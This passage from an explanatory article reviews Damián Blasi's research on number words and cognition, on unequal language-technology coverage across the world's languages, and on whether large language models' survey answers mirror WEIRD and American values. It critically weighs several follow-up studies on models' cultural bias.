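Much of the early evidence came from the Pirahã of Brazil, whose language has no exact number words, but they differ from the people psychologists usually test in almost every other way. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided this problem by testing 30 adults from a single population, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. The Tsimane' language has words for large numbers, but some adults can count much further than others. In a simple matching task, participants reproduced quantities exactly only within the range they could count, and approximated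 beyond it.

Schooling might improve both counting and matching, but that alone wouldn't explain why people matched exactly only within their own counting range. The result also weighs against the view, set out in *Does Grammatical Structure Accelerate Number Word Learning?*, that number words may label concepts people already have. That view remains plausible for one, two and three, which people can tell apart without counting.

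Edward Gibson, one of the study's authors, told Medical Xpress (2022) that people could use their fingers instead of words, as long as they had some independent way of representing the number. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* cites a study in which Indigenous Australian children whose languages have no words for high exact numbers did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Indigenous children often used spatial arrangements where the Melbourne children relied on language.

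### Objections and replies

Many people associate linguistic relativity, the idea that a language influences how its speakers think, with the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. The idea still makes many linguists uneasy. In the blog post *The far-reaching consequences of universal translation* (2022), a linguist who describes their training as "post-Whorfian" doubted some of the review's claims.

Culture is the most serious complication. Blasi and his co-authors concede that language and culture may be inseparable for most practical purposes. Their answer is to compare individual features, such as one grammatical distinction and one cultural practice, instead of whole languages and societies. They are wary of studies that link the lack of an obligatory future tense to higher savings and less smoking. Speakers of related languages share customs as well as grammar, so the correlation may simply reflect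 common ancestry.

Blasi thinks societies develop open-ended counting systems when they trade or store goods such as grain. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (2025) describes this kind of change in Amazonia, where contact and economic pressure have led speakers to invent number expressions or borrow them from Spanish. Culture may explain why people acquire number words, but the words may still be what allows them to keep track of exactly 14 objects.

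Blasi accepts that many of the effects are small, and he doesn't expect every difference between languages to matter. He claims that the range of possible influence is "much wider than what has been historically accepted". He adds that experiments finding no difference often compare similar languages. English and German are close relatives, and even English and Chinese both put the subject before the verb and the object after it, and have few word endings. This is a fair criticism of the null results, but it doesn't show that more distant languages would produce an effect.

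Blasi does not think that some languages give their speakers an advantage over others. He told the BJKS Podcast that he knows of no convincing case, at least in the past six to eight thousand years, in which a language's structure helped make a group dominant. He also knows of no society that needed to count but lacked the words for it.

### What researchers could do differently

The review suggests that psychologists check universal claims against open databases of languages and cultures, do more fieldwork, and share authorship fairly with colleagues outside English-speaking countries. Until they have better samples, they could add "in English" to their claims. They could also recruit more widely online, where the review counts almost 1.2 billion English speakers, about 900 million Chinese speakers and about 400 million Spanish speakers. Online recruitment is the easiest of these changes,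 but it mostly reaches speakers of major languages and would have missed the Jahai, Cha'palaa and Tsimane' speakers who supplied much of the evidence above.

Blasi was still making the case in August 2026, in a discussion with Cooperrider. Some recent research has followed this advice on a small scale. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) studied Awetý, a language spoken by about 365 people in Brazil. The second author, Wary Kamaiura Sabino, is a linguist and native speaker, and Majid was the last author.

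The team found that Awetý has exactly 20 number expressions, based on hands and feet. Ten means roughly "our hands are complete" and twenty "our feet are complete". An earlier description had put the limit of Awetý counting at five or ten. Twelve speakers matched sets of up to 20 wooden blocks with about 95 to 97 percent accuracy, whereas a psychologist who relied on the earlier description would have expected them to struggle well before 20. They did not reliably differ from 12 Portuguese speakers, although the samples were too small to rule out a difference. The team didn't test larger sets, so it is unknown whether Awetý speakers' exact matching ends where their number words do.

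## Measuring whom language technology serves and whom language models resemble

Software is biased towards English in much the same way as psychology is. Blasi measured this bias while at Harvard, with the computer scientists Antonios Anastasopoulos of George Mason University and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University. Both work in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for language tasks such as translation and speech synthesis. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021), they estimated how well this software meets the needs of the world's speakers. The three contributed equally to the paper, which they posted in 2021 and published in 2022.

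### Counting people or counting languages

Their measure combines utility and demand. Utility is a system's performance in a language divided by the best performance attainable on the task. If a program answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, and a perfect score is possible, its utility is 0.8. For tasks with no attainable maximum, the team divided the system's performance by the best result in any language.

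Demand is each language's share of the total need for the technology. It depends on the number of speakers, *n*, and an exponent, τ (tau), which anyone using the measure can set between 0 and 1:

demand = *n*^τ ÷ (the sum of *n*^τ over all languages)

global metric = the sum of demand × utility over all languages

The result is 0 if nobody benefits from the technology and 1 if it works perfectly in every language. When τ is 1, every person counts equally, so a language's weight is its share of the world's speakers. When τ is 0, every language counts equally, however few people speak it. Suppose there were only three languages:

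| Speakers | Utility | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.5 | Weight at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 90 million | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 10 million | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| **Global metric** | | **0.945** | **0.81** | **0.5** |

The same software looks nearly perfect at τ = 1 and mediocre at τ = 0. The right value can't be determined from data, because it depends on whether one cares about people or about languages. The choice of τ also changes which languages should get investment next. At τ = 1 the priorities include Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which software already serves fairly well. At intermediate values they shift to large but neglected languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and near 0 to very small ones such as Warlpiri in Australia.

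Because the metric is an average, it can rise while the gap between languages widens. If the largest language in the example had a utility of 0.9, raising it to 0.91 would add as much to the metric at τ = 1 as raising the middle language from 0.5 to 0.6. For this reason, *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) used the metric for Indian languages but added a Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when a system works equally well in every language and approaches 1 when it works in only one.

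### What the 2021 snapshot found

Translation from English scored 0.25 with every person weighted equally but about 0.005 with every language weighted equally, because published results covered 101 of some 6,500 languages. The standard question-answering tests covered 17 languages. Speech synthesis covered more than 630 because of a single project, but in most of those languages the speech was about half as good as in English.

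The team scored translations by their overlap with a human translation, and set the maximum at the score for translating between Serbian and Croatian, whose speakers understand each other easily. No system translating English into Japanese could be expected to match that, so the figure of 0.25 doesn't mean that translation software was a quarter as useful as it could have been. Comparisons between languages are more informative. Across all translation partners, German scored 0.356 and Burmese 0.092.

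Researchers' attention was just as uneven. By the team's count, about 233 million people spoke Bengali but not English, and the team found two studies of translation from Bengali into English and none from English into Bengali. For German, which 30 million people spoke without also speaking English, it found 25 studies of translation into English and 33 from English.

Blasi and colleagues also searched more than 60,000 NLP papers for the names of languages. The economic output associated with a language predicted the number of papers about it better than its number of speakers did. They estimated that output by assigning each language a share of its country's GDP equal to its speakers' share of the population. Nahuatl speakers, for example, are 1.3 percent of Mexico's population, so the team assigned them 1.3 percent of its GDP, as if they were as rich as the average Mexican. The finding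 therefore reflects the wealth of countries more than the wealth of language communities.

Papers that dealt with more languages didn't attract more citations, so academic rewards did nothing to correct the imbalance. Many papers never named the language they studied, which usually meant it was English. The team saw more progress in the task of producing the right form of a word (such as "runs" from "run"). Small, carefully prepared data sets are enough for this task, so linguists around the world could contribute them cheaply. Translation and speech need far more data and money.

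### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 figures are out of date, as they predate ChatGPT and the spread of large language models (LLMs). Language coverage has since grown greatly. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents in many languages, cites a speech recognition system that covers more than 1,600 languages and a translation system that covers 1,600.

Quality still varies by language and model. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by having them translate texts through other languages and back. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 out of 100 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 79.4 on poorly resourced ones, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. Speakers of small languages therefore depend more on access to the best models. But even those models can struggle. In *IndicParam* (2025),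 a test in low-resource languages of India, Gemini 2.5 averaged about 70 percent on questions about the languages themselves, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 averaged about 50 percent.

Language models sometimes handle other languages better than English. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 short comprehension questions in 12 languages, such as who had deceived whom. GPT-4o was right 94 percent of the time in Spanish, 92 percent in Catalan, 82 percent in English and 59 percent in Japanese. Native speakers scored at least 94 percent in every language. GPT-4o did much better in Catalan than in Japanese, which has far more speakers and was among the best-studied languages in the 2021 survey. These models are now old, but the ranking suggests that wealth and research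 attention don't reliably predict how well models handle a language.

In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) give the strongest recent evidence that the gap is growing. They counted the models and data sets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, at the end of each year from 2020 to 2025. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four. The number of speakers explained only about 30 percent of the variation between languages (on a logarithmic scale). Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with 31 million.

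This agrees with the 2021 finding that speaker numbers predict investment poorly. But a count of models measures effort, and the ten-thousandth English model adds very little for English speakers. The gap in what people can do with the software is probably much smaller than the gap in the number of models, and could even be shrinking.

### GPT's answers to the World Values Survey

A chatbot's answers could be in perfect Amharic and still reflect an American's opinions. Mohammad Atari, a cultural psychologist who was then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, led *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), a study of whose opinions LLMs' answers reflect. The study objected to the common claim that these models perform like "humans", because people in different societies think and behave so differently. Blasi was the fourth of five authors and Joseph Henrich the last.

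The team used the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of values and beliefs based on national samples of adults. From its latest wave, conducted from 2017 to 2022, they took the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They asked OpenAI's GPT the same questions and sampled 1,000 responses to each, roughly the size of a national sample. Cleaning the data left 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain and Germany. GPT's answers were farthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

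The team then correlated each nation's average answers with GPT's and compared these similarity scores with the nation's cultural distance from the United States, a measure of how much a population's survey answers differ from Americans'. Across the 49 nations with available data, similarity to GPT fell as cultural distance rose, with a correlation of -.70 (-1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

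The paper's abstract links this number to "cognitive psychological tasks", but in the results section it comes from the survey of values, so quoting the abstract alone misstates the finding.

The two correlated measures are also not fully independent, because the cultural-distance scores come from earlier waves of the WVS. If GPT answers like an American, its answers will almost inevitably differ more from those of countries whose answers differ more from America's. Data from outside the survey provide better support. A country's similarity to GPT correlated at .85 with both GDP per person and the UN's Human Development Index, and at .69 with the share of people online.

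In one of two smaller tests that went beyond opinions, GPT had to choose the two most closely related words in each of 20 sets of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People from WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, which belongs to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair it with shampoo, which is used on hair. Among 31 human populations, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

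In the other test, the researchers asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, as WEIRD participants do, whereas people in many other societies more often mention family and social roles. This shows how GPT describes an average person when asked in English, but it does not show that GPT has a WEIRD self-image.

### Which GPT, and how close to Americans?

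The model in the preprint is most likely GPT-3.5, though the main text calls it only "GPT". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists it as GPT-3.5, which fits the date. But the same entry includes tests of translation and cultural prompting that don't appear in the preprint's results, so the entry may combine two studies.

In either case, the team tested one company's model and recorded its default answers. They didn't report asking it to answer as, say, a Pakistani would, so the findings cover only the answers users get when they don't specify a culture.

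GPT can also be closest to Americans without being very similar to them. Atari and colleagues condensed the 262 variables into fewer dimensions. On the two most important, which together accounted for 34.3 percent of the variation, GPT again sat near WEIRD nations, but on the third and fourth it was an outlier relative to all the human populations. They acknowledge this, but describing GPT simply as "WEIRD" leaves it out.

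*Which Humans?* has attracted a lot of attention, though no journal appears to have published it. A Harvard listing dates the working paper to September 2023, and Henrich's website still listed it as a preprint in August 2026.

### Is the training data to blame?

The researchers attributed the bias to the training data, using the phrase "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". This is plausible, because people in poorer countries are less likely to be online and English dominates the text from which LLMs learn, but the team didn't test it. Developers also tune their models with human feedback, and the people who give it could introduce the same bias.

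Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly in *Whose Values Prevail?*. They compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with the populations of 64 countries and territories on 47 WVS questions. The model matched richer and Western populations better, and wealth was the strongest predictor. Since OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, the team used internet statistics as a substitute. A country's number of internet users was unrelated to how well the model matched it, which is evidence against the idea that the volume of text determines the match. Internet freedom explained part of the bias, but most of the effect of wealth remained.

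Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, gave the WVS to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. All five models' answers matched those of people in WEIRD countries better than those of people elsewhere, but this was least true of BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages. This fits the training-data explanation, although the models also differ in age, size and later tuning.

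*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports contrary evidence. AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, didn't move towards Arab values, and three Chinese models from the Qwen2.5 series gave answers typical of societies that value self-expression. The AceGPT result is weak evidence because its developers built it on Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English. The Qwen results are harder to dismiss. The study attributes the findings more to the test, a set of ten questions in English, than to the training data.

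*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) raises a broader objection to this kind of survey. People's values tend to be fairly consistent, but an LLM can express different values in different contexts. Its survey answers may therefore be a poor guide to what it would tell a user asking for advice about a marriage or a job. A study with 262 variables is less affected by oddities in individual questions, but adding questions can't correct a bias that comes from the survey format.

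### Newer models

The Western lean has persisted in later models. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024) compared five versions of GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and found that all resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later versions which country to represent improved the match for most countries. However, according to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), such instructions move the answers only part of the way towards those of the target country. Models' answers also vary much less than real people's, so 1,000 responses from an LLM are a poor substitute for responses from 1,000 citizens.

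Atari's team has also repeated the work with newer models and a Spanish version of the questions, and he said in IT Brief Australia's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026) that the results were largely unchanged. Spanish is a fairly easy test because it's a major European language with plenty of text online, so testing in Amharic or Urdu would be more informative.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) asks models for advice instead of giving them survey questions. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini responded to ten personal dilemmas, in versions set in ten countries and seven languages. Compared with WVS data for each country, the advice was too individualist overall, especially for Nigeria. It was too collectivist for Japan, where the models seem to have followed a traditional stereotype that current survey answers don't support. The bias was strongest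 on marriage and gender roles and reversed on authority at work. These results are the best evidence that the pattern affects real use, and they also show that "Western" describes the bias too simply.

Zhou and colleagues question whether developers should remove all of this bias, arguing that some WEIRD answers are worth keeping. When asked if a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 answered "never", as did 91 percent of respondents in New Zealand but only 23 percent in Tajikistan. They also argue that models which resemble WEIRD countries less tend to violate human rights principles more. By their count, 15.6 percent of BLOOM's answers violated these principles, compared with 11.9 percent of GPT-4's.

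The trade-off they describe depends heavily on those two models. Qwen was much less WEIRD than GPT-3.5 but had almost the same rate of violations (14.0 against 13.9 percent), while the more WEIRD Llama-3 had a higher rate (14.7 percent). BLOOM, Qwen and GPT-4 also judged the answers, including their own, although their judgments matched human ones in 91 percent of a sample of 150. With only five models, GPT-4's low rate could be due to careful safety training just as easily as to its resemblance to WEIRD countries.

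### What Blasi himself says about AI

Atari led *Which Humans?* and has explained it to the press, so its slogans aren't necessarily Blasi's personal views. Blasi has made few public statements on AI. On 3 March 2023, six months before the preprint, he spoke at *Artificial Intelligence and Anthropogeny*, an online CARTA symposium on AI and human origins. CARTA counted nearly 650 viewers from 38 countries and regions. The speakers also included researchers working on machine learning and human sociality.

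In his talk *Human Languages and Their Cognition(s)*, Blasi (2023) extended the argument of his 2022 review from psychology to AI. In his view, people who design, test and deploy AI extrapolate the peculiarities of English and other very large languages to the rest of the world's languages.

His ICREA profile is more optimistic. It describes his recent work as a search for "synergies" between human cultural and linguistic diversity and AI, especially LLMs, which suggests he thinks each could help researchers study the other. He does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI or on how governments should regulate it.
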